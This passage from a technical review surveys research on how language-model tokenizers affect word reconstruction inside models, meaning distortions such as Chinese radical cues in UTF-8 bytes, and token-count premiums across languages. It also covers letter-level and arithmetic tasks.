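The last of these tests shows that feed-forward steps matter but doesn't show what they do. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) argues that the model computes a word from its pieces and that it can therefore rebuild a word partially. In a lookup, the pieces would act as a key that either finds a stored word or doesn't.

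Canonicity measures how similar a model's hidden state for a word split into two tokens is to its hidden state for the same word as a single token. It is the cosine similarity between the two states near the end of the network, with the split word's state taken at its second token. A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. In Llama 2 7B, "fo" plus "lder" scored 0.94 and "fo" plus "od" scored 0.51, while "po" plus "or" scored 0.91 and "err" plus "or" scored 0.48.

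They used thousands of such pairs to separate the two steps. They ran the model on both words of a pair, copied one component's output from the successful run into the failed one, and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word. A score of 0% means no effect, and 100% means that the run for "error" represented "poor" as well as the run for "poor" did. In pairs that shared their last piece, copying the second layer's attention output moved the result 53% of the way. In pairs that shared their first piece, like "folder" and "food", the same copy moved it only 1%, but copying the feed-forward output moved it 53%. Attention therefore passes on which piece came first, and the feed-forward step combines that with the last piece.

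The outputs of the three most important attention heads (the parallel units within an attention step) aligned only weakly with the finished word's vector, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. When Busigin and Pinter scaled the feed-forward output up from zero to its normal size, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, whereas a strict lookup should have produced a jump. Kaplan and colleagues had already called their lexicon "soft", meaning that several vectors may combine to form one word, so the accounts differ less than the words "retrieve" and "compose" suggest.

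The same division of labour appeared in twelve models from eight families, although the number of layers it took depended on the models' positional encoding. Words split into more pieces needed only a few more layers. In Llama 2, two-piece words were mostly complete by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6, with the middle pieces passing information along.

Some cuts still changed the model's behaviour a great deal. When Busigin and Pinter cut "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicted nearly the same continuations as for the whole word, such as "technology". When they cut it into "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if "d" had started a new word. The second cut falls between morphemes, so cutting there does not guarantee that a model will rebuild the word. Across all the words they tested, the fifth with the highest canonicity led to the same most likely next token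 as the uncut word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

### Text cut into single characters

An extreme version of this test gives single characters to a model trained on ordinary tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) measured the effect on many benchmarks and found that it varied widely between models. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it reports a loss of 3.6 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B, 21.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for OLMo 2 7B.

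Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked for the missing word tokens in the hidden states of three models. They counted a token as recovered if it was among the five closest vocabulary entries at any character position. The table gives the highest recovery at any layer, and the change in accuracy, on ARC-Easy:

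| Model | Word tokens recovered | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.8% | −2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.9% | −35.8 |

Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but lost far more accuracy, so the total recovered does not explain robustness across model families. Timing may explain part of it, because a model seems to have to recover a word early enough to use it. Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest much later. Yang and colleagues also removed the recovered tokens' directions from the hidden states, and accuracy fell sharply when the removal started in the early layers but hardly changed when it started in the late ones.

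### Units between tokens and words

Models combine tokens into parts of words as well as whole words. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) applied the repetition test to both in *Defragmenting Language Models*. The tokenizer they studied splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". They could read "Lay" from the hidden state at "ay" in the first layer, and "Layla" from the hidden state at "la" in the fifth. Words built up from the front in this way in several languages, including Gujarati. Mehta and colleagues call this process subword detokenization.

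"Lay" exists as a step because the tokenizer cut "Layla" after "L" and "ay", not because it is a meaningful part of the name. Another tokenizer would presumably lead to other steps, even if the model still reached the same name.

Intermediate units like these can be added to the vocabulary to shorten text in the many languages that need far more tokens than English for the same content. Kaplan and colleagues had already turned whole words from the inner lexicon into new entries. This cut the number of tokens that Llama 2 processed by 10.5% to 14.5% across three collections of text. On English Wikipedia, its next-token accuracy hardly changed, going from 52.2% to 51.9%, but it fell to 47.3% when the new entries started from the average of their pieces' vectors instead. The rebuilt representation therefore contains information that the pieces alone do not supply.

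Mehta and colleagues extended this method to parts of words in FragMend. FragMend takes a small sample of text in one language, finds the strings that the model can repeat from a single hidden state, and adds those missing from the vocabulary. Each new entry gets its starting vectors from the hidden state in which the string first became readable, and a short round of training then adjusts only the vocabulary's vectors. In tests on 14 languages, FragMend added two to three times as many entries as the whole-word version.

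How well the method works depends on how well the model has learned the language. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, FragMend used fewer tokens than the whole-word version in every language. Accuracy did not fall for Hindi, Gujarati and Serbian, but it fell consistently for languages that the model does not officially support, such as Amharic and Scottish Gaelic. FragMend's advantage over averaged vectors was also smaller in small models. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to weaker hidden states. Detokenization may therefore be least reliable for the languages the model has learned least well.

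### Why bytes carry clues to Chinese radicals

To test whether tokenization affects the meanings a model learns, a researcher needs words that share a token arbitrarily, and Chinese has many. Its characters contain components called semantic radicals, which often hint at meaning. For example, the characters for "tea" (茶) and "stem" (茎) both have the grass radical. A language model doesn't receive the strokes of a character, but Haslett (2025) points out in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models* that the bytes that encode the character contain a clue to the radical.

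A Chinese character's first two UTF-8 bytes are a clue to its radical, because engineers in the early 1990s numbered the characters in order of radical. Characters with the same radical therefore usually have neighbouring numbers, and UTF-8 gives each block of 64 neighbours the same first two bytes. For example, "tea" is 232, 140, 182 and "stem" is 232, 140, 142. In a database of 4,895 characters, Haslett found that two characters chosen at random share a radical about 2% of the time. This rises to about 11% if they have the same first byte and about 84% if they have the same first two bytes.

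It falls short of 100% because a new block begins every 64 characters, whether or not the radical changes there. For example, 骆 ("camel") and 驮 (the load a pack animal carries) both contain the horse radical, but a block ends between them, so "camel" starts with the bytes 233 and 170 and the other character with 233 and 169. The bone radical comes soon after the horse radical in the numbering, and 骷 ("skeleton") falls in the same block as "camel". Llama 3 has a token for each of these byte pairs, so "camel" shares its first token with "skeleton" but not with the other horse character.

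Such mismatches are exceptions. Characters with the same first token share a radical about 70% of the time in GPT-4, 92% in Llama 3 and 94% in GPT-4o. A model that learned to infer the radical from the first token would usually be right, and researchers could tell from its errors that it had learned this.

### Haslett's six experiments

Haslett tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In the first three experiments, he compared characters that shared a first token, a radical, both or neither. He controlled for shared radicals and similarity of meaning when estimating the effect of a shared token. He measured similarity of meaning with FastText, an older program that represents words by the contexts they occur in.

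| Experiment | Result | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do two characters share a radical? | Effect of a shared token on "Yes" answers | +22 points | +54 points | +43 points |
| 2. How similar are their meanings, from 1 to 5? | Effect of a shared token on the rating | +0.59 | +0.26 | +0.74 |
| 3. Which of five characters is the odd one out? | Effect of sharing the others' token on being chosen | −29 points | −46 points | −43 points |
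| 4. Do two characters share a radical? | Correct "Yes" answers with one token per character, and with three | 22%, 99% | 43%, over 99% | not tested |
| 5. Which of five characters is the odd one out? | Choice of the one with a different radical, with one token per character, and with three | 41%, 99% | 59%, over 99% | not tested |
| 6. Which of five European words is the odd one out? | Choice of a word with the same suffix and final token as the others, and with only the same suffix | 20%, 34% | 20%, 34% | 20%, 26% |

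In experiment 1, a real shared radical also made "Yes" more likely for all three models, so they could detect radicals to some extent. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered "Yes" more often for pairs that shared only a token than for pairs that shared only a radical. The question in experiment 1 mentions radicals, which might lead a model to rely on parts of characters. Experiment 2 asked only about meaning, and shared tokens still raised the ratings.

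Experiment 3 presented models with four characters that shared a radical and a first token, along with a fifth that varied. Models were less likely to pick out the fifth if it shared the token. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 again gave the token more weight than the radical, picking out the fifth more often when it shared only the radical than when it shared only the token.

A larger vocabulary gives more characters their own token, which avoids misleading splits but also removes the separate bytes from the model's input. GPT-4 splits 89% of the characters in the database, while GPT-4o, which has a larger vocabulary, splits 57%. Experiments 4 and 5 compared characters that take one token with characters that take three, one for each byte. They left out Llama 3.1 because it had too few three-token characters. Both GPT models detected radicals much less accurately in the single-token characters, even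 though these are more common and presumably appeared far more often in training.

The gap in scores in these two experiments is good evidence that whole-character tokens hide radicals, but weaker evidence that these tokens make a model worse at understanding common characters. Most characters with the same radical start with the same byte, so a model could do well on three-token characters just by matching first tokens. Haslett accepts this and regards it as the advantage of short tokens. The figures for GPT-4o also come from only 17 pairs and 9 groups of three-token characters. Experiment 5 treats the character with a different radical as the right answer, although common characters may differ in meaning in more obvious ways.

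Experiment 6 applied the idea to suffixes in Catalan, Czech, English, Finnish, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Swedish. In one English example, "fermenting", "professing", "captioning" and "enveloping" all end in the token "ing" for GPT-4, while "whimpering" ends in "pering". A model that recognised the suffix shared by all five words should choose "whimpering" no more often than chance (20%). GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose the differently tokenized word 34% of the time, and Llama 3.1 did so 26% of the time. The effect was statistically significant in English for all three models. It was significant in all languages but Hungarian for GPT-4, all but two for GPT-4o and all but five for Llama 3.1.

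A real difference in suffix had a much larger effect than a misleading token. GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked out the word with a different suffix over 90% of the time, and Llama 3.1 did so about 60% of the time. In the two GPT models, the misleading token had about a fifth of the effect of a real suffix, so they relied mainly on the suffix but were partly misled by the tokenizer's split.

### Whether the two sets of results conflict

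The findings may conflict because they concern different words. Busigin and Pinter could study only words that have their own tokens, and these are mostly common. The characters that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 split are rare, because byte-pair encoding had already merged the common ones. Haslett suggests that this is why shared tokens affected these two models more than GPT-4 in experiment 1. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) used probes to identify words and their grammatical forms in 25 models, and rare words caused most of the errors there too.

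But frequency does not fully explain the effect. In experiment 2, GPT-4o's similarity ratings changed less than GPT-4's, although its characters were rarer. The European words were all among the 50,000 most common in their languages, and they still showed an effect. Frequency also makes simpler evidence hard to interpret. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models generally do better when the tokenizer splits none of the words in an input, but inputs with rare words may be harder anyway.

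The measures differ too. The logit lens asks which word is closest to a hidden state, and a hidden state can be closest to the right word while keeping some trace of its tokens. Suppose that the hidden states of two unrelated words each consist of the word's own vector and a remainder left by a token they share. If the two word vectors and the remainder are all at right angles, and each hidden state has a cosine similarity of *c* to its own word, the similarity between the two hidden states is

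similarity = 1 − c²

With *c* at 0.95, typical of the successful cuts in Busigin and Pinter's study, two unrelated words have a similarity of about 0.10 instead of 0. With *c* at 0.5, close to the score for "fo" plus "od", the similarity is 0.75. These numbers are upper limits for this simple case, because real remainders would rarely be identical. A model could therefore identify nearly every word correctly and still represent words with shared tokens as slightly too similar. The errors would be larger for words that it rebuilds badly.

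If this is right, shared tokens should also have an effect inside models. Haslett, Chan and Hsiao (2025), in *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient*, tested this in 17 languages by comparing how similar words' hidden states were at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B with how similar the words were in FastText. The correlation was 0.26 for pairs without a shared token and 0.14 for pairs with one, because unrelated words that shared a token had overly similar hidden states. Layer 12 comes after the layers where most detokenization happens. However, the researchers averaged the hidden states over all of a word's tokens, and the detokenization account predicts a whole-word representation only at the last token. Their result therefore shows that traces of tokens persist in the model, but leaves open whether they persist in the rebuilt word.

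Tokens are often useful clues to meaning, for people as well as models, so these traces may not simply be errors. In the same study, people recognised a word faster if they had just read one that ended with the same token, and shared letters alone did not explain the difference. Haslett and Cai also found that words that share a token tend to be closer in meaning than words that share a string of the same length. Haslett's experiments deliberately used cases in which shared tokens are misleading.

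Haslett also notes two possible causes of his results. A model may use the tokens each time it processes a character, or it may have learned during training to associate "camel" with "skeleton" and stored that association in its representation of the whole character. In the second case, detokenization could work perfectly and still produce a skewed meaning. Running his tests on models that differ only in their tokenizers, such as the *TokSuite* models, could show whether the odd groupings change with the tokens, but could not by itself distinguish the two causes.

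Mehta and colleagues observed detokenization in Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, so the finding is not limited to Llama 2. Evidence that the tokenizer's units leave lasting marks in newer models is only indirect. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that sentences with the same words but different meanings are often closer in a model's hidden states than sentences with the same meaning in different words. They found such errors throughout the layers of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and even in Qwen3-Embedding, a model trained to compare meanings. But these sentences shared whole words, so the result is weak evidence about pieces of words.

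Nobody appears to have repeated Haslett's six experiments on the leading models of 2026. Repeating them would require new characters, because each vocabulary splits different ones. The change from GPT-4 to GPT-4o reduced the usable items in experiment 1 from 1,286 to 130. If vocabularies keep growing, fewer characters will have a misleading first token, and more will have a radical that the token hides completely.

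## Languages the vocabulary splits badly

The same text can take several times as many tokens in one language as in another. The tokenization premium measures the difference relative to English:

premium = tokens in the language / tokens in English, for the same content

A typical tokenizer gives "I drink tea." four tokens. In Malayalam, a language of southern India, the sentence is "ഞാൻ ചായ കുടിക്കുന്നു.", and in Amharic, the most widely used language of Ethiopia, it is "ሻይ እጠጣለሁ።". How many tokens these take depends on how much of each script the vocabulary contains:

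| Longest units available | Malayalam tokens | Malayalam premium | Amharic tokens | Amharic premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single bytes | 57 | 14.25 | 25 | 6.25 |
| Single characters | 21 | 5.25 | 9 | 2.25 |
| Whole words | 4 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.75 |

Real tokenizers mostly fall between these rows. Marketplace's *The hidden cost of using AI in another language* (2026) reports a similar comparison by the Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research (CLEAR), which used translations of "People should benefit from AI, regardless of the language they speak". Across 200 languages, token counts differed by a factor of up to 17 in one model.

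### Where a premium comes from

Some of the extra tokens come from UTF-8, which uses three bytes for each Malayalam or Amharic character. A byte-level model would therefore need 57 units for the Malayalam sentence and 12 for the English one. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) found that even in character-level and byte-level models, encoding lengths differ more than fourfold for some pairs of languages.

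A language whose characters take several bytes each can still need few tokens if enough of the vocabulary is devoted to it. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) counted tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages, using seven tokenizers released in 2023 and 2024. Chinese characters take three bytes each in UTF-8, but with the tokenizers of two Chinese models, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese text took 0.90 and 0.84 times as many tokens as the English.

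A language usually gets entries in the vocabulary by being common in the tokenizer's training text, but it can also share entries with related languages. Asturian, a small Romance language of northern Spain, is absent from Common Crawl, the web archive behind many training sets. According to IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on CLEAR's analysis, the vocabulary still splits Asturian fairly well because it uses the Latin alphabet and resembles languages such as Italian. Script also matters in India. With GPT-4's tokenizer, *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports a token premium of 4.78 for Hindi but 1.36 for Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English usually written in Latin letters. The English words in Hinglish explain part of the difference.

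Tokens per word, a common measure called fertility, exaggerates how many extra tokens languages with long words need. Silfverström (2026), in *The Nordic token tax*, points out that "meeting" is one token in a recent OpenAI vocabulary, while the Swedish "mötet" is two, "mö" and "tet". But "mötet" means "the meeting", because Swedish attaches the article to the noun, and the English phrase is also two tokens. The premium avoids this problem by comparing whole texts. Rich word structure can still raise the premium, because a language that gives each noun or verb dozens of forms uses each form less often, so fewer forms are frequent enough to get their own vocabulary entries.

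Finally, some translations are longer than others. Two independent translations of the declaration into Brazilian Portuguese had premiums of 1.22 and 1.15 with the same tokenizer. Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole written in Latin letters, had premiums between 2.11 and 2.21 with all six tokenizers that Câmara classes as global. If better vocabularies barely change a premium, the wording of the translation is a likely cause.

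### What newer vocabularies have changed

Câmara's figures for two OpenAI tokenizers, GPT-4's from 2023 and GPT-4o's from 2024, show that the recent improvement has been uneven.

| Language | 2023 tokenizer | 2024 tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 9.55 | 2.31 |
| Bengali | 6.11 | 1.69 |
| Hindi | 5.41 | 1.53 |
| Arabic | 2.72 | 1.19 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 |
| Yorùbá | 4.63 | 3.14 |
| Guarani | 2.53 | 2.11 |

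The Indian languages lost most of their premium, while Amharic kept about two thirds of its premium. These figures come from one legal text, and other texts give different values. Câmara cites a 2026 audit by Roy, Roy and Patel that used Python tutorials and found 2.37 for Yorùbá with the 2024 tokenizer, compared with 3.14 for the legal text.

The Vietnamese row in Câmara's results is probably wrong. The premium is 3.56 with the 2024 tokenizer and about 4 with most of the others, but only 1.47 with Qwen 2.5. Unicode can store an accented Vietnamese letter as either one character or a plain letter followed by separate accents. Qwen's tokenizer converts the second form to the first before splitting the text. If the declaration's text used separate accents, the other tokenizers had to encode accents that most Vietnamese text does not store separately.

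The 2024 figures may still describe OpenAI's models fairly well. On his blog, Simon Willison cites an experiment by William Liu in which the reported token count for a set of 31 test texts was the same, 44,794, for seven models from GPT-5.5 to the GPT-6 family. Other companies' models also split some languages into more tokens than English. In November 2026 Silfverström, a co-founder of the company Klang, ran 3,000 sentences through twelve of the newest models from nine developers. Swedish took between 32% and 68% more tokens than English, and Finnish up to twice as many.

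Providers usually charge by the token, so a premium of 6.76 makes an Amharic prompt 6.76 times as expensive as the same prompt in English. The Amharic prompt also takes longer to process, and a model with room for 128,000 tokens can hold only as much Amharic text as would take about 19,000 tokens in English. The model could still represent each Amharic word normally if it rebuilds words from their tokens in its early layers.

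### 123 models and 54 tokenizers

*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, by Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, is the largest comparison of matched models so far to test whether splitting also affects learning. It covers 123 models trained with 54 tokenizers, which differed in algorithm, pre-tokenization, byte encoding and training text. The models in the main comparison had 1.27 billion parameters and vocabularies of about 128,000 entries, and were trained on 9.2 billion tokens of the same mixture of 31 languages.

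The main outcome was BPB on sentences translated into every language. The same sentence takes more bytes in Tamil than in English, so BPB values for the two languages are not on the same scale, and the useful comparisons are within a language. In all 31 languages, changing the tokenizer changed BPB more than changing the random seed did. Differences between languages accounted for 99.4% of the variance in BPB, but because the scales differ, this doesn't show that tokenizers hardly matter.

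Languages with less text in the model's training data were more sensitive to the choice of tokenizer. The rank correlation between a language's share of that text and the spread of its bits per byte across tokenizers was −0.52, or −0.69 without Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which do not mark word boundaries. Russian and German, which had large shares, varied least relative to their averages. Chinese had the widest spread, followed by Bengali and Korean, even though its share was the sixth largest. When the researchers measured bits per sentence instead, Bengali and Tamil, the two languages with the least text, had wider spreads than Chinese. The researchers warn that languages with little text tend to use different scripts from those with a lot, so they cannot fully separate the effect of script from that of the amount of text.

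A second test excluded languages from the tokenizer's training text but not from the model's. This raised BPB for every language, most for Chinese (by 0.264) and Korean (by 0.088). The increase tended to be larger for languages with less text, but that correlation (−0.33) was significant only after further adjustments.

### Whether one language's gain is another's loss

A fixed vocabulary size seems to force a trade-off, since an entry for Tamil takes the place of an entry for something else. The best tokenizer varied by language, with 16 of the 54 ranking first for at least one. On average, two languages' rankings ordered about 71% of tokenizer pairs the same way (mean Kendall's τ = 0.418).

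In practice, the trade-off was small. Extending the tokenizer's training text from the six languages with the most data to all 31 lowered BPB for 30 of them, and English BPB changed by less than it varied between random seeds. The tokenizer with the best average across languages ranked eleventh or better for each of the ten languages with the least text. The choice of tokenizer makes little difference for languages such as Russian, so they lose little from a tokenizer that isn't the best for them.

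Giving languages with little text an even larger share had the opposite effect. The researchers took five tokenizer designs and gave every language except English an equal weight in the tokenizer's training text. In all five, average BPB rose for the 15 languages that previously had the smallest weights. They then inverted the shares, so that the languages with the least model training text got the most tokenizer training text. Tamil received the largest share and had the largest rise in BPB of any language, 0.267. Two tokenizers with randomly shuffled shares did not hurt the languages with little text significantly more than the others.

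The researchers suspect that there was too little text to train the new entries. A token must occur often enough for training to adjust its vector properly. Suppose a model sees two million tokens of a language. If the vocabulary has 1,000 entries for that language, each occurs 2,000 times on average. If it has 20,000 entries, the tokens are longer, so the same text might contain only one million of them. Each entry then occurs 50 times on average, and many occur far less often.

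Two further results fit this explanation. The models had gone through their training text two or three times, so a rare token mostly reappeared in contexts the model had already seen. When the researchers used a larger collection without repetition, Tamil's BPB rose by only 0.14, and the harm no longer fell mainly on languages with little text. In another test, they trained tokenizers on text from many more languages than the models would ever see. BPB on 183 languages outside the models' training text then rose by 0.20 to 0.42 in all four comparisons, as expected if a vocabulary entry is of little use when its vector is never trained.

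### How far to trust bits per byte here

As explained earlier, some vocabularies give a model a lower BPB before any training. The vocabularies here are nearly the same size, so an untrained model's BPB on a language depends almost entirely on how many tokens the language takes. A tokenizer trained without Korean should split Korean into more tokens, so the model starts with a higher BPB. Part of the penalty for leaving out a language may therefore come from this higher starting BPB rather than from what the model learned.

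For the inverted shares, BPB's bias runs in the opposite direction. More Tamil in the tokenizer's training text should mean fewer tokens per Tamil sentence and a lower BPB before training, yet the trained model ended up worse on Tamil. This result is the more convincing of the two because the bias should have made the harm to Tamil look smaller.

The amount of training text also matters, as it did in *TokSuite*. When the researchers adjusted for it, the link between compression and BPB was significant in only one of four versions of the analysis. They suggest that some earlier studies credited good compression with gains that came from training on more text. They had already equalised the amount of text for the inverted shares, so this objection doesn't apply to Tamil.

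Evidence from tasks is more limited. In 21 of 24 languages, accuracy on MultiBLiMP, a multilingual counterpart of BLiMP, varied between tokenizers by more than random seeds would explain. On several harder benchmarks the models scored close to chance, and the study's conclusions cover only text prediction.

### Tokenizer or data

Language models do worse in many languages with rich word structure, such as Turkish, and researchers disagree about why. Lundin and colleagues (2026) are among those who blame the tokenizer. They tested ten models on school and university exam questions in 16 African languages and found that accuracy was lower in languages with more tokens per word, for every model and in all five subjects. *The Hidden Cost of Tokenization* (2026), a position paper, likewise argues that tokenizer design directly affects performance as well as cost.

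In *Why Do Language Models Perform Worse for Morphologically Complex Languages?* (2025), Catherine Arnett and Benjamin Bergen argued that the performance gap comes mainly from differences in the amount of training data. They found some evidence that tokenizer quality contributes to the gap and none that alignment with morphemes does. The gap shrank most when they compared languages with equal amounts of training text, after correcting for the number of bytes each language needs to express the same content. The correction matters because a gigabyte of text in a language that needs twice as many bytes as English contains half as much content.

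The correlation that Lundin and colleagues found between high fertility and low accuracy fits both views. A language that is rare on the web gets few vocabulary entries and little training text, so the two would go together even if fertility did no harm. An earlier version of their study, *The Token Tax* (2025), also shows that a gap in accuracy can shrink for reasons other than fertility. Models trained to reason before answering scored 8 to 12 points higher on African languages than other models. On the hardest subject, the gap between English and the African languages fell from about 25 points to between 12 and 14.

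The 123 models were trained on the same text, so the tokenizer must have caused the differences within each language, and data cannot be the whole explanation. But the study can't show how much of the gap between English and Tamil is due to the tokenizer and how much is due to data, because bits per byte is not comparable across the two languages.

The causes also seem to interact. A blog post, *Tokenization is Killing our Multilingual LLM Dream*, argues that a model with a good representation of a language needs less data to learn it, so a bad tokenizer does the most harm to the languages with the least text. The finding that these languages are more sensitive to tokenization supports this. The amount of data also affects how useful a vocabulary is, since the results for Tamil show that a larger vocabulary needs more data before it helps.

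None of these studies compared the concepts that models form in different languages. A low score on exam questions in Yorùbá may mean the model has seen fewer of the relevant facts in Yorùbá, or that it doesn't connect a Yorùbá question to facts it learned in English. A higher BPB may mean only that the model predicts the next piece of a split word less well. Evidence that splitting distorts meaning has to come from tests like Haslett's, and those mostly covered Chinese and European languages.

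### Remedies and what they achieve

The most direct remedy is to build the vocabulary with the language in mind. The 30-billion-parameter model from Sarvam, an Indian developer, has a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* reports that this model has premiums of 1.31 for Hindi and 1.39 for Marathi, compared with 4.78 and 5.04 for GPT-4. Another Sarvam model, Sarvam-M, has the same vocabulary size and premiums (1.79 and 2.14) as Mistral-Nemo, from the French company Mistral, and appears to have inherited Mistral's tokenizer. Further training on local text does not change the premium unless the developer also replaces the vocabulary.

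Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) found in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* that simply enlarging vocabularies did not reduce differences between languages. The differences shrank when they chose a suitable vocabulary size for each language or allowed merges across spaces, and these merges also improved compression overall. Choosing a size for each language is easier with separate tokenizers than with one that all the languages share.

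Câmara reports that Tucano, a Brazilian model whose vocabulary was built from Portuguese, had a lower premium than every global tokenizer for 11 of 13 languages of the Global South that use Latin letters. For Guarani, its premium was 1.61, compared with 2.11 for the best global tokenizer. Câmara suggests that shared spelling conventions may be part of the reason.

This conclusion is doubtful, because a premium is a tokenizer's count for a language divided by its own count for English. As *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* points out, a tokenizer that handles English badly therefore looks better than it is. Tucano's premium for Portuguese is 0.64, so it needs about 1.56 times as many tokens for English text as for the same text in Portuguese. Its whole advantage for Guarani disappears if it needs at least 31% more tokens for English than the best global tokenizer does, which seems likely for a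 vocabulary built from Portuguese. Dividing every count by one fixed English count, as *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* also does, avoids the problem.

Developers can screen candidate tokenizers without training a language model on each one. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut used nine tokenizer properties, such as compression and how evenly the tokenizer uses its entries, to predict which of two tokenizers would give a lower average BPB. The predictions were right for 73.5% of pairs when each property had one value per tokenizer, and for 89% when it had a separate value for each language. They recommend starting by giving each language a share proportional to its available text, and testing any departure from those shares.

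Developers with a finished model can extend its vocabulary instead. Câmara cites Churchill and Skiena (2026), who reduced the premium for 12 languages with little text by adding entries. However, lower premiums do not guarantee better answers. FragMend had losses in officially unsupported languages, which often have the highest premiums.

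## Letters, numbers, code and DNA

A vocabulary built mainly from prose also has to encode spelling questions, sums, computer programs and biological sequences. A single character often matters in these, and a token that joins several characters can hide it from the model.

### Letters inside a token

GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The letter "r" appears once in "str" and twice in "berry", but before training, nothing in the vector for "berry" indicates its two "r"s. The model has to learn the spelling of each token separately. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, found 22 different tokens in GPT-4's splits of "strawberry" with different capitals, spaces and punctuation.

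Models still learn a good deal about spelling. To find out how, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained small models on altered text in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* They tested whether a probe could predict from a token's input vector whether the token contained a given letter. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training text | BPE tokens | Whole words as tokens |
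|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Each word given a fixed random spelling | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Every letter replaced at random each time | 58.2% | 50.0% |

Fixed random spellings preserve grammar and meaning but remove their connection to letters. For example, plural nouns no longer tend to end in "s". The large fall in accuracy suggests that models learn much of what they know about spelling from such connections.

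The probe still beat chance with BPE tokens on random letters, which contain no spelling patterns, so the information must come from the tokenizer itself. If a vocabulary includes "est", the tokenizer will rarely produce "es" followed by "t" within a word, because it would have merged them. So which tokens appear side by side depends slightly on their letters. In a similar experiment with an artificial tokenizer, accuracy was 62.4%, and it fell to 50.1% when Sato and Sasano destroyed these patterns by swapping tokens at random.

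This knowledge is weaker for long tokens. On ordinary text, the probe was right 80.4% of the time for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% for those of seven or more.

Language models, especially larger ones, add to the letter information in their input vectors when a question requires it. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, put words in a sentence that contained no question about them and probed 16 open models. All 16 represented the word's first, last and most frequent letters, and about 70% of this information was already in the input vectors. When the prompt contained a question about a letter, more information appeared in the later layers at the position where the model would answer, and the increase was greater in larger models. The probes could read a word's length only at the answer position, not from the word's own tokens. The study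 used probes without interventions, so it doesn't show how the models use this information.

### What the CUTE benchmark tests

Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024), in *CUTE*, tested whether models can use what they know about spelling. CUTE stands for Character-level Understanding of Tokens Evaluation. *StochasTok* (2025) lists examples of its questions, including these:

| Task | Question | Answer |
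|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Spell out "there" | t h e r e |
| Containing | Is there a "c" in "there"? | No |
| Similarity | Which is closer in spelling to "happy", "glad" or "apply"? | apply |
| Insertion | Add "b" after every "e" in "there" | thebreb |
| Deletion | Delete every "e" in "there" | thr |

Other tasks involve replacing or swapping letters. Most have a version that uses words instead, such as adding "is" after every "the" in a sentence. If a model can insert words but not letters, it can follow the instruction but has trouble with letters.

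Edman and colleagues found this pattern in open models with 7 to 132 billion parameters. The models spelled common words very well but were much worse at changing letters. Command-R+, one of the larger models, was up to 72.8 percentage points worse at inserting letters than at inserting words. Most models did no better than chance at judging which words had similar spellings.

The tokenizer is only part of the explanation for errors in counting. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on far more words and related their errors to how the tokenizer had split each word. Success in counting a letter had almost no correlation with the number of tokens (−0.05 on average), and correlated more strongly with the length of the word (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31). Finding a letter's position was harder than counting, and GPT-4o did worse at it when the letter was inside a longer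 token. Tokenization therefore seems to interfere more with locating a letter than with counting it.

Small open models still count letters badly. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports accuracy close to the 33% expected from guessing, and Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the word. But such failures are a poor guide to general ability, since scores on spelling tasks correlated only weakly with scores on other tasks in the models that Lopardo and colleagues compared.

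### Where the carries fall

Some tokenizers split numbers into groups of up to three digits, starting from the left, but written arithmetic groups them from the right, as commas do in English. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, showed what difference this makes with the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536:

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the right | 8, 302, 080 | 3, 529, 456 | 11, 831, 536 |
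| From the left | 830, 208, 0 | 352, 945, 6 | 118, 315, 36 |

When digits are grouped from the right, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups above it: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. Every carry in this example stays within a group except the last, which makes the leading group longer.

When the tokenizer groups digits from the left, 208 + 945 = 1153, so a 1 carries into the group to its left, which becomes 830 + 352 + 1 = 1183. The parts of the answer are then 1183, 153 and 6. Because the answer has one more digit than the numbers being added, regrouping its digits from the left produces the token "315", which combines the last digit of 1183 with the first two of 153.

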